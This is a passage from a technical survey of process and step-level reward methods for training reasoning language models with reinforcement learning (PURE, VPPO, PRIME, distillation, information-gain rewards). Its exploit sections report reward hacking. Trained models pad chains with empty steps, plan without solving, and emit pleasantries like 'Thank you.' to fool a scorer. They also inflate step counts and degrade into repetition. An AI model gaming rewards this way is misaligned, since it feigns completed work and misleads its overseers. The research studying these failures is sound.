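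Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, replaced them with sampling. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) followed the same method. A model writes eight continuations from each step, and the step counts as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. This test is lenient, because a step from which only 10% of continuations succeed still gets a positive label 57% of the time ($1 - 0.9^8$), even when it contains an error that the model occasionally repairs. Labelling by sampling also takes about ten times as many samples as scoring whole responses, according to *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). More recently, *SPRM* (2026) computes a credit for each step and trains on its sign, but drops the label when a second, counterfactual calculation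 gives the opposite sign.

### Why adding up the scores fails

Adding all the scores to the outcome reward, which is the obvious way to use them, can give a wrong chain a positive reward. Suppose the scores run from −1 to 1, and a three-step chain gets 0.6 and 0.8 for its first two steps and −0.9 for its last, which is wrong. If the outcome reward for a wrong answer is 0, the chain's total reward is +0.5.

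The returns from the first, second and third steps onward are +0.5, −0.1 and −0.9. Raising the probability of the first step might be fine, since it was a good step. The bigger problem, a common one with step bonuses, is that the total grows with the number of steps, so enough extra steps can outweigh any fixed reward for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, with PPO on maths problems and added the step scores to an outcome reward worth 5. The responses filled up with short steps that contributed nothing to the solution. In one response, the model was asked for the tenth term of a sequence and wrote sensible steps that scored above 0.9, followed by steps consisting of an emoji, the word "ready" and the word "nothing". These later steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but every score was added to the return, and the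 response's total return was 146.

Accuracy on the MATH test set, taking the most probable token at each position, was as follows:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 30.6% |
| + summed step scores | 11.2% after one pass over the data |
| + normalised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| + clipped scores | 30.3% |
| + differenced scores | 30.7% |
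| + clipped and differenced scores | 31.4% |

Using a learned model that scores only the finished response made no difference (30.6%), which isn't surprising when a verifier already supplies the true outcome.

### Clipping and differencing

The last three rows of the table are the remedies that Gao and colleagues proposed. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

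$$r_k' = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scored 0.97 now gets a reward of 0, and the "ready" step, which scored 0.12, gets -0.38. Because no step can get a positive reward, padding no longer raises the total. But on a question that the model can't solve, the best policy is now to write very few steps.

*Differencing* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the verifier already scores the ending. Scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 become rewards of 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. When the rewards are summed, the later scores cancel, much as they do in a progress reward. The return from any step before the last is therefore that step's own score plus the outcome reward, so later padding can't raise an earlier step's credit.

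However, this method subtracts the next step's score, whereas a progress reward subtracts the previous step's. A high-scoring step therefore lowers the reward of the step before it, which the model has already written, and gets full credit itself. As a result, a safe restatement that scores 0.97 still earns more credit than a difficult but necessary step that scores 0.7.

Using both remedies scored 0.9 points higher in the table than the outcome reward alone, and it helped on nearly every measure across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained. That is a modest gain for the extra work of training and running a second model. The remedies' main effect was to prevent the severe failure that the summed scores had caused.

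A few months later, *DeepSeek-R1* listed such scorers among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. They lead to reward hacking, and retraining the scorer to counter it takes a lot of resources. General reasoning has no natural unit that counts as a step. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Cui and colleagues add that correctness may be the wrong standard, because a mistaken step can help by ruling out an approach.

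### PURE: scoring a chain by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues argued that the scorers were good enough and the summing was at fault. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished answers, they usually rate each answer by its *lowest* step score. PURE, their method, trains with the same rule. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a chain of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

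$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

For the chain with scores 0.6, 0.8 and −0.9, all three steps now have a return of −0.9. If the error had come first, the returns would be −0.9, 0 and 0.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform the scores and leave the summing in place. Each score is multiplied by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

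$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the weights favour the lowest score. At $T = 1$, the weighted scores in the example are 0.10, 0.10 and −0.64, which add up to −0.44. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in training, the first two weights are below one in a million, and the sum is almost exactly −0.9.

PURE loses part of the benefit of dense rewards, because the two good steps before the error receive the same −0.9 as the error, much as they would under an outcome reward. Its signal still needs no reference answer, can differ between two wrong responses, and can't grow with the number of steps.

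The experiments used three models (Qwen2.5-7B and two specialised for maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and about 8,000 problems. One run per model used only the verifier, one used only the scorer, and one used the scorer throughout plus the verifier on a random tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Verifier only | Scorer only | Scorer + 10% verifier |
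|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with a scorer also needed about 30% as many training steps to match the verifier's accuracy on one benchmark, MATH-500. Training with ordinary summing collapsed at step 25, with or without the verifier. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to about 30%, well below the untrained model's.

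The model that scored 53.3% beat the verifier-only run by 5 points, but nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, where it scored 82.5% and the verifier-only run scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks the average lead is 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, with one answer per question, which makes lucky results on small sets more likely. For the other two models the gain is spread more evenly, so the mixed reward probably helps, though by less than the 5-point lead implies.

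### Three exploits and a sudden collapse

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models gamed the scorer.

The first exploit appeared when step scores were summed. Steps that restate the problem or plan an approach score well because they contain little that can be wrong, while steps that carry out the calculation risk a low score. The model therefore learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

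Another exploit came from the baseline, the average that the training program subtracts from returns to compute advantages. An early version subtracted the other responses' average *per-step* reward once for every step. When that average is positive, this penalises responses with more steps, as does normalising all the step rewards in a group together. The model learned to put its entire solution into one step, which defeats the point of scoring steps. Averaging over tokens instead of steps removed this incentive.

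Fixes that relied on the scorer alone did not prevent the last exploit, in which the model stopped solving problems and wrote only "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so it scores a pleasantry before it can detect that no solution follows, and the pleasantry itself contains no error. Taking the minimum over steps also favors short replies, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The exploit eventually appeared in every scorer-only run. In one of them, the verifier's measured accuracy fell sharply at training step 270 while the scorer's reward kept rising. Checking a tenth of the problems against reference answers prevented the exploit, because a reply like "Thank you." never matches a reference answer.

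Training could collapse even with the mixed reward, as it did in a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process rewards doubled. Until step 360, long, repetitive responses had all been wrong and did no visible harm. At step 361, some responses that repeated themselves up to the length limit had a right answer, and the verifier accepted them. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had crashed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these accepted responses caused the collapse. The timing fits, but they report that giving such responses a reward of zero "does not help much", because the model found kinds of repetition that their detector missed. The model may also have been breaking down already, with the repetitive correct responses as an early symptom. Either way, the scorer did not prevent the collapse, since its training data contained no endless repetition.

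### Using the scorer only to find the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes VPPO, a method that uses a process reward model's scores only to locate the first wrong step. It limits them to this use because benchmarks for these models mostly test whether they can find that step, which has a definite answer, while nobody can say whether a sound step deserves 0.8 or 0.9.

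The model numbers its steps, and the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the error. Every token in a correct response earns a credit of 1. In a wrong response, tokens before the error earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0. To get each token's advantage, the program averages the credit within each response, averages those results over the group, and subtracts that mean from the token's credit. In a group of four wrong responses where the tokens before the error make up 40%, 20%, 0% and 0% of the text, the response averages are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.075. Tokens before the error get an advantage of +0.425 and all other tokens get −0.075. Under GRPO with only a final-answer reward, every token in this group would get an advantage of zero because all four responses are wrong.

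Wrong responses often contain work worth keeping. Among 3,000 of them, 88% had at least one correct step, and the part before the first error averaged 34% of the steps. Liu and colleagues also found eight problems (of 30 from AIME 2025) that a model failed in all 32 attempts but solved at least once when it continued from one of its own correct beginnings. Some of these successes may be due only to the extra attempts, since 32 continuations from each beginning could give a problem up to 1,024 more.

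The training results are better evidence. VPPO had higher average accuracy than GRPO over eight maths benchmarks: 35.4% against 33.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 38.0% against 36.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and 44.8% against 42.9% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. Mixing the average step score into the outcome reward did worse than plain GRPO on all three models. Each VPPO training step took about 1.1 times as long as a GRPO step.

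The model exploited these scores through *step inflation*, which means splitting its reasoning into more, smaller steps. A large step with an error near its end counts as wrong, but if the model splits it into ten small steps, the first nine may pass and earn credit. The number of steps rose sharply during training. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding credit from the text just before the error, over a stretch equal in length to the prompt. This reduced the splitting and raised accuracy. But a fixed buffer covers only the text next to the error, so a model that fills the early part of its response with true but useless remarks still gets credit for them. In a group where every answer is wrong, nothing else earns any credit. Liu and colleagues call for a more principled fix.

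### Paying for the answer only if every step checks out

A scorer can also act as a gate. The response earns the outcome reward only if the answer is right and every step passes, so a right answer from bad reasoning earns nothing. Extra steps can't add reward, which removes the incentive to pad.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this in a setting where steps can be checked almost perfectly. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs that record which quantity depends on which, so a program could convert each solution into a graph and compare it, node by node, with the true one. They trained tiny models, of 100 million parameters, on problems of 11 to 14 operations and tested them on problems of up to 20. They compared the gate with weighted mixtures of the outcome reward and the fraction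 of correct steps. Rewards that included the steps raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on the hardest problems. The gate and a mixture that gave the steps 80% of the weight both produced good results.

However, the test also counts an answer as correct only if all its steps are correct. The models with process rewards were therefore trained on the test's criterion, while the outcome-only model was not. The gain shows that gating makes reasoning more valid when a program can check it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether gating produces more right answers.

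When a learned scorer replaces the exact check, small error rates compound over the steps of a chain. If the scorer wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a flawless 10-step chain passes 82% of the time and a flawless 30-step chain 55%. This favours short chains, and chains made of a few large steps, even when they are no better. The gate also can't help with silent groups, because wrong answers still get zero. It can even create more silent groups by turning some right answers into zeros.

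### PRIME: a token reward from two models' probabilities

All of these scorers can be exploited because they stay fixed while the model being trained changes. Retraining them on new responses would help, but that normally requires new step labels. PRIME, from Cui and colleagues, avoids the need for step labels by deriving token rewards from a model trained only on final outcomes.

The scorer is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a token is

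$$r(y_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)},$$

where both probabilities depend on the prefix, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. If the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the reward is $0.69\beta$. With the two reversed, it is $-0.69\beta$. The program adds up these rewards over the response and trains the scorer so that the total is high for correct responses and low for wrong ones. It never needs a step label. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had shown that when a model of the final outcome takes this log-ratio form, the running total up to any token can be read as an estimate of the outcome, and each token's reward as the change in that estimate.

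*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a weakness in this reading. Training fits only the total reward for the whole response, but the method uses the values at every prefix. Rewards of +2 and −1 on two tokens fit the label exactly as well as −1 and +2. Responses that have the same beginning but different endings constrain the split somewhat, though long chains seldom share much text.

In PRIME, the scorer starts as a copy of the reference model, so every token reward is initially zero. It then trains on each new batch of responses, using the verifier's labels. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, PRIME matched the training reward of a run using only the outcome reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 28% longer, so the total time was about half. PRIME's most useful result on reward hacking is its comparison of frozen and updated scorers. The frozen scorer, which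 had extra training on 500,000 examples, was at first highly accurate at telling right responses from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell steadily as the model changed, while the updated scorers became more accurate.

One of PRIME's ablations raises doubts about whether the dense part of the reward is doing the work. Write $v_t$ for the scorer's running total before token $t$ and $v_{\text{end}}$ for its final total. Cui and colleagues compared two ways to credit a token:

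$$A_t = R - v_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_t = R + (v_{\text{end}} - v_t).$$

The first uses the scorer only as a baseline, while the second, PRIME, uses it as a reward and did much better. But the two differ only by $v_{\text{end}}$, which is the same for every token in the response, so the advantage in this test came from a second score for the whole response, not from finer credit within it. (The section on compute describes a more direct test of such rewards.) Because $v_{\text{end}}$ is a nonzero final potential, the guarantee for progress rewards doesn't apply.

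Constantly updating the scorer stops exploits that lead to wrong answers, since the next batch of labels counts against them, but it doesn't stop exploits that the verifier accepts. If a repetitive response happens to end in the right answer, as in PURE's collapse, the verifier rewards it, and the scorer is then trained to reward it too.

Scores that Cheng and colleagues collected suggest that any lasting benefit is small. On their five benchmarks, the published PRIME model averaged 48.9%, while two verifier-only models built on the same base averaged 48.0% and 48.3%. The comparison is rough because the training data differed.

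### Distillation from a stronger teacher

Instead of training a scorer, one can use a better model's probabilities directly. In *on-policy distillation*, the model under training (the student) writes a response, and a fixed teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in it. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the quantity to minimise as

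$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\pi_i^T, \pi_i^S),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $D$ measures how far apart the teacher's and student's distributions are at position $i$. A common version is equivalent to rewarding each token with $\log(\pi^T/\pi^S)$. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is −1.61, and if the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is +0.59.

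This signal is dense and exists even when every answer in the group is wrong. It is also harder to inflate than a step score, because the log-ratio, averaged over the student's own choices, is never positive and reaches zero only where the two distributions match. If the program credits each token with the rewards of all later tokens, the student can still gain by steering into a loop of repeated text. Both models are almost certain of the next token there, so their distributions nearly match and the penalty almost vanishes. The definition above avoids this because the update adjusts the student's distribution at each position and ignores how a token affects the text that follows.

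The remaining weakness is the method's reliance on a teacher. When the method is used alone, the teacher's mistakes become training targets, with no verifier to correct them. *ReTeach* (2026) points out that the method also needs a stronger model to learn from, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

### Self-distillation: a teacher that has seen the answer

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the same model as student and teacher. The model processes the student's response twice, once with only the question in its prompt and once with the reference solution added. In the second pass it acts as the teacher, generating no text and only computing the probability of each possible next token at every position in the response. The extra information can also be feedback, such as the output of a failed program. Some methods train on this signal alone, and others combine it with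 GRPO's advantage by adding or multiplying, according to *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026). When every response in a group gets the same reward, GRPO's advantage is zero, so multiplying still gives no training signal for that group.

Giving a teacher model the solution may not enable it to locate the error in a student's response. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues tested this in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (October 2026). They took wrong responses from three models, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on logic puzzles and two levels of competition maths, and marked the erroneous sentences. They then measured whether the solution changed the teacher's predictions more at the first error than elsewhere, and whether it made the student's wrong tokens less likely. They scaled both effects by the normal variation in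 error-free parts of the same response, so zero means that the effect at the error is no different from the effect in those parts.

For the first question, the nine combinations of model and task gave values between −0.17 and +0.21. For the second, where a useful signal would give a clearly negative value, eight of the nine values were between −0.14 and +0.17. Averaged over a whole response, the signal didn't even distinguish right responses from wrong ones to the same problem, and using a larger teacher didn't improve the results.

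Maniparambil and colleagues found that the solution became useful once a critic model used it to write a critique. The critic read the question, the solution and the response, then quoted each wrong sentence and explained the mistake. When the critique replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt, the teacher reacted at the error (+0.63 to +1.20) and lowered the probability of the student's wrong tokens (−0.29 to −0.90). On the logic puzzles, its top choice after an error was a word like "Wait" or "But" 24% of the time, against 5% with the solution. The quotation mainly affected where the teacher reacted, and the explanation affected what it changed.

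These figures are for critiques by GPT-5.2, which was also one of the two judges that decided which sentences were errors, so some of the agreement comes from using the same model for both. But the students' own critiques had the same but smaller effect, and in a test on errors labelled by people, critiques again pointed to the error and solutions didn't. The evidence from training is still limited. Training with critiques beat both GRPO and the solution-only teacher, but only over 100 steps on 320 puzzles. Each training step took 6% longer when the student wrote its own critiques.

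A critique can also be wrong. In the analysis, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's own critiques pointed to a place within five sentences of a real error in only about 20% of its wrong responses, compared with 57% to 67% for GPT-5.2's. Critics were prompted to flag too much rather than too little, and the student learns to avoid any sound step they flag.

Two other papers from 2026 also suggest that the plain self-teacher is unreliable. Arib, Akter and Swapnil (2026), in *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, found that training on its token probabilities alone lengthened responses and lowered accuracy. They added a second target, which trains the student to attend to the same parts of its own text as the teacher does. This raised average accuracy by 5 to 8 points over the token signal alone, across three model sizes, and cut the text generated in training by 74%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026),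 in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, tested the teacher's suggestions one at a time, by forcing a suggested token into the student's response and checking whether the student could still reach the right answer. Reliability depended on the token's position, so their method gives later tokens more weight. Early in a response, a teacher that has the answer can favour a shortcut that the student cannot complete without it.

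## Rewarding information gain

When the training data contain the correct answer, a program can measure progress without generating any text. After each step of the chain, it appends the correct answer and computes the probability the model gives those tokens. A step that raises the probability earns a reward. Each measurement takes one extra pass over a short answer, which requires much less compute than sampling continuations or forcing the model to answer after each step. But the measurement depends on one exact wording of the answer and on the model's own probabilities, either of which can make it misleading.

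### From uncertainty to a known answer

Suppose that after a prefix $s$ the model gives each possible answer $y$ the probability $p(y \mid s)$. Its uncertainty about the answer is

$$H(Y \mid s) = -\sum_y p(y \mid s)\log p(y \mid s),$$

and the average of this over prefixes is the *conditional entropy* of the answer. The information gain of a step from $s$ to $s'$ is the fall in uncertainty, $H(Y \mid s) - H(Y \mid s')$. The formula is the same as for policy entropy, except that it covers whole answers instead of next tokens.

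A model can become more certain by becoming wrong. Say a question has two possible answers and the model starts at 50% for each. If a faulty step moves it to 90% for the wrong one, its uncertainty falls from 0.693 to 0.325, and the step has an information gain of +0.37. Training methods therefore use the known answer $a^*$ and pay for the change in its log-probability:

$$g = \log p(a^* \mid s') - \log p(a^* \mid s).$$

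The faulty step now gets $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) averaged this quantity over many questions to evaluate chains, before others used it to train models. Steps with a low gain tended to be the ones that human labellers had marked as wrong in PRM800K.

The two definitions are closely related. Averaged over questions, the log-probability that the model assigns to the right answer is the negative of the sum of the true uncertainty and the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's. So a step can earn a reward by supplying information, which reduces the uncertainty, or by bringing the model's distribution closer to the true one, which reduces the divergence.

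A mathematics question already determines its answer, so the true uncertainty is zero from the start, and a reasoning step can only help the model work out what the question implies. A search engine returns facts that the question doesn't contain. The largest improvements from rewarding information gain have come from search.

### Log-probability or probability

Some methods reward the change in the probability of the correct answer instead of the change in its logarithm. If that probability is 0.05 given only the question and then 0.20, 0.10 and 0.80 after three steps, the rewards for the steps are 0.15, −0.10 and 0.70.

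| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the step | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | |
| Log gain | +1.39 | −0.69 | +2.08 | +2.77 |
| Probability gain | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.70 | +0.75 |

The first step receives half of the total log gain but only a fifth of the total probability gain. The gap widens when the answer is very unlikely. A step from 0.0005 to 0.002 still has a log gain of +1.39, but its probability gain is 0.0015, which is too small to matter. Using logarithms therefore rewards the early steps on hard questions, but log gains have no lower limit. A fall from 0.2 to 0.0001 gives a log gain of −7.6, which outweighs the total gain from the whole example.

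Either sum depends only on the first and last probabilities, and equals $\log(0.80/0.05)$ or $0.80 - 0.05$. The intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, with the answer's log-probability or probability as the potential.

A program can also measure a step's marginal gain against the highest level so far instead of the previous level. The log gains are then +1.39, 0 and +1.39, so the setback in step 2 carries no penalty. The sum is unchanged in this example because the response ends at its peak.

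The probability form is close to MRT's progress bonus, but MRT estimated the probability by sampling forced answers. If only one wording counts as correct, a single forward pass computes that probability exactly.

### Learning to Think

The third version of *Learning to Think*, by Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), describes a method called L2T that combines a gain with a penalty. L2T divides the chain into episodes, and episode $z_k$, which follows the context $s_k$, earns

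$$r_k = J(s_k, z_k) - J(s_k) - \beta\,\big[I(\theta_k; s_k) - I(\theta_{k-1}; s_{k-1})\big].$$

$J$ is the probability of a correct answer, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\beta$ is 0.6. The term $I(\theta; s)$ is the mutual information between the weights and the context, or how much information the weights have absorbed from the context. The penalty is meant to discourage the model from absorbing more than it needs.

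The paper calls the first part an information gain *in the parameters*, meaning that the new weights $\theta_k$ are supposed to reveal more about the right answer than $\theta_{k-1}$ did. It approximates this gain by the change in the probability of a correct answer when the episode is added to the context. It justifies the approximation by arguing that both quantities rise as the model becomes more accurate, but this shows at most that they move in the same direction. L2T computes a probability gain much like the one in MRT, and this requires no change in the weights.

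The penalty is harder to make sense of. With $g_k$ as the gradient of the episode's log-probability, the paper estimates it as

$$(\theta_k - \theta_{k-1})^\top\, g_k g_k^\top\, (\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}) = \big(g_k \cdot (\theta_k - \theta_{k-1})\big)^2.$$

The matrix $g_k g_k^\top$ is a one-sample estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its weights. L2T works with a compressed version of the weights to save computation. To first order, the right-hand side is the square of how much the change in weights would alter the episode's log-probability.

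But a model's weights don't change while it writes a response. In the paper's pseudocode, the program computes the rewards for every episode before it updates the model. Within a response, $\theta_k$ equals $\theta_{k-1}$, so the penalty is zero.

The penalty could still have an effect if the program computed a hypothetical update for each episode. It would then fall mainly on episodes with large gradients, which tend to be long or improbable, so it would partly penalize length. This is a guess, but it fits the ablation, in which the model trained without the penalty used about 12% more tokens and was less accurate.

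The main results are average accuracies over five maths benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Length penalty | MRT | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3% | 63.3% | 59.6% | 64.1% | 65.1% |

On AIME problems, L2T also used about half as many tokens as GRPO and about 20% fewer than the other process-reward methods. The plain length penalty lowered accuracy below the untrained model's in all three cases.

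The lead over MRT is less certain than it looks in the table. For the two small models, the GRPO and MRT averages match Qu and colleagues' published averages to the decimal, so Wang, Qiang and colleagues probably copied them instead of repeating the training. If so, some of the two-point lead could come from other differences between the setups. They did reproduce MRT for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the lead is one point. The cause of the lead is also unclear, though it may be the penalty, since the gain term is nearly the same as MRT's.

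### Search agents

A search agent answers a question over several *turns*. In each turn it reasons, queries a search engine and reads the results, until the last turn, when it answers. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the log gain as the reward for each turn. After a turn, the program appends a stock sentence saying there is now enough information, followed by the correct answer, and averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens. The turn's reward is the change in this average. The reward for the last turn is an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference.

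The program normalises the gains and the F1 scores separately within each group. Every token the model writes in a turn then gets the sum of the normalised rewards from that turn onward. To avoid a separate pass for each turn, the program appends one copy of the answer per turn to the response and lets each copy attend only to the text up to its own turn. This adds less than 0.02% to training step time.

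They trained two Qwen2.5 models with 16 responses per question and up to ten turns of Google search. These are the average F1 scores on seven sets of questions:

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Log gains only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Final answer + log gains | 48.9 | 60.2 |
| Final answer + probability gains | 48.0 | 59.4 |

Adding the gains raised the score by 17 points for the small model and 8 for the large one, far more than progress rewards have added in mathematics. Using logarithms instead of probabilities changed the score by less than a point. Much of the improvement probably comes from silent groups, because even when all 16 responses fail, some searches will have found better evidence than others. The small model had more silent groups and also improved more.

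As with other step rewards, normalising the gains weakens the cancellation and penalises responses with more turns whenever the group's average gain is positive. This side effect may usefully discourage a search agent from taking extra turns.

The run with only log gains matched or beat GRPO without any outcome reward. Wang, Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward can't be hacked, but one run that didn't collapse can't establish that. They also tested whether the agents reached right answers through bad reasoning. For questions that both the IGPO and GRPO agents had answered correctly, they removed the final answers and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining text. With the small agents, it succeeded for 94.6% of the IGPO chains and 91.2% of the GRPO chains. With the large agents, the figures were 92.0% and 89.0%. The IGPO chains may have contained better reasoning,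 but a chain that stated the answer early would also pass, because the researchers removed only the final answer.

In *IG-Search* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model's first search had the highest average gain, its second a lower one and its third the lowest throughout training. The paper interprets this as a sign that the gain measures real information, since the first search starts with no evidence. That may be right, but a log-probability can't rise above zero, so a successful first search leaves less for later ones to gain, whatever the gain measures.

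The same quantity can guide sampling instead of serving as a reward. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) starts new branches mainly from points in a search where the answer's likelihood has risen, so less of a fixed budget goes to unproductive searches.

### Gain toward a reference chain

The probability of the final answer may barely move during the early steps of a long solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, therefore measured progress toward a whole reference chain. For each training question, the model sees the correct answer and writes several chains that lead to it. The program keeps the chain that makes the answer most probable. It then cuts each ordinary response into steps of equal size and asks, after each step, how probable the rest of the reference chain has become:

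$$r_i = \max_t \big[\log \pi(o^*_{\ge t} \mid q, z_{\le i}) - \log \pi(o^*_{\ge t} \mid q, \text{masked } z_{\le i})\big].$$

Here $q$ is the question, $z_{\le i}$ is the response up to step $i$, and $o^*_{\ge t}$ is the reference chain from point $t$ onward. The program tries several values of $t$ and takes the best match. The second term is a baseline, computed with the model's own steps masked out. Without it, a step could score well just because the reference chain continues with a stock phrase that is likely after any text.

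P2S scores individual steps but combines the scores into one weighted average for the response, so every token gets the same advantage and no credit is assigned within a response. The program uses this average only when every response in the group is wrong. It ranks these failed responses by how close they came to succeeding, which gives a training signal to groups that would otherwise have none.

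With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, P2S scored 70.7% on DROP, a reading test that involves counting, sorting and arithmetic, compared with 68.4% for GRPO after the same kind of supervised warm-up. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 77.3% and 74.4%. On open-ended medical questions, the smaller model scored 24.3% with P2S and 22.9% with the best baseline. Each medical score is the average verdict of three language models acting as judges.

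In ablations on DROP, the step reward helped only with a good reference chain and little weight on the beginning of the response, where the model may still be exploring. Accuracy was 68.4% without any step reward. With the reward, it was 66.2% when the program picked the reference chain at random instead of choosing the best one, and 68.0% when a plain average of the step scores replaced weights that favour later steps.

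### When the answer's likelihood is the whole reward

The log gains of a response add up to the final value of $\log p(a^*)$ minus its initial value. The initial value is the same for every response to a question, so one can skip the step rewards and reward each chain with $\log p(a^*)$ at its end. Experiments with this simpler reward therefore show what the sum of the gains encourages a model to do.

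*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared such rewards on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The baseline was an ordinary outcome reward, with advantages computed as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy on two sets of maths problems with short answers. The first number in each cell is the accuracy when the model always picks the most probable token, and the second is the accuracy when it samples each token from its output distribution.

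| Model and problems | Outcome reward | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7%, 41.4% | 44.2%, 41.4% | 43.3%, 34.7% |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9%, 55.4% | 56.5%, 53.3% | 56.8%, 44.2% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6%, 28.5% | 31.8%, 28.5% | 32.4%, 18.0% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3%, 38.6% | 38.7%, 36.8% | 37.9%, 25.8% |

When the model always picks the most probable token, the three rewards perform about equally well. With random sampling, the log-probability reward does 7 to 13 points worse than the outcome reward. This is because the log-probability reward falls as much when the right answer's probability drops from 0.01 to 0.001 as when it drops from 1 to 0.1. The model therefore learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, and random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

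The results were very different on tasks with long answers that no verifier can check. On a set of mathematical proofs, training with the log-probability reward shortened Llama's chains from an average of 474 tokens to 9 and Qwen's from 226 to 5. These counts include 5 formatting tokens, so almost nothing was left. On a collection of general instructions, both models' chains shrank to about 15 tokens.

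The reward rose and stayed high, so this isn't a collapse in the usual sense. The models predicted the reference proofs better than before, but only as well as models trained directly on the proofs without a chain of thought, so reinforcement learning had added nothing.

The probability reward left the chains of thought on the proofs intact because the models learned almost nothing from it. Before training, Llama's average log-probability per token was about −1.29. At that average, the probability of the exact text of a 300-token proof is about $10^{-168}$, so every response earns a reward of practically zero.

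Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial shortening of the chains to the models before training, in which longer chains correlated with a *lower* log-probability of the reference answer. Training therefore favoured short chains from the first update. The same correlation existed for the maths problems with short answers, where the chains also shortened at first but then grew longer again, presumably because working out a number helps to predict it. For a proof, the answer contains the reasoning, and a chain written beforehand may do little to predict the exact words that somebody else chose.

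Two remedies, a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for every token below a minimum length, kept the chains long but made the results worse. A third, training the models first to write the reference answers after a chain, also stabilised the length, but these models only matched direct training on the proofs. An earlier method that uses a related log-probability reward, JEPO, eventually beat direct training on long answers, with about ten times as much training. So the chains may be useful after all, but few people would do that much training to benefit from them.

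### Where the measurement goes wrong

The most obvious way for the model to game this reward is to state a guess early. If the guess is right, the answer's probability jumps, and the guess is credited with a gain that should have gone to the later working. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and states a guess drawn from its own distribution. The probability rises to 0.9 if the guess is right and falls to 0.067 if it is wrong. The average gain in probability is $0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.333 = 0$. The average gain in log probability is −0.75, because the logarithm gives more weight to the falls than to the rises. Blind guessing therefore doesn't increase the average reward, whether the reward is based on probability or log probability.

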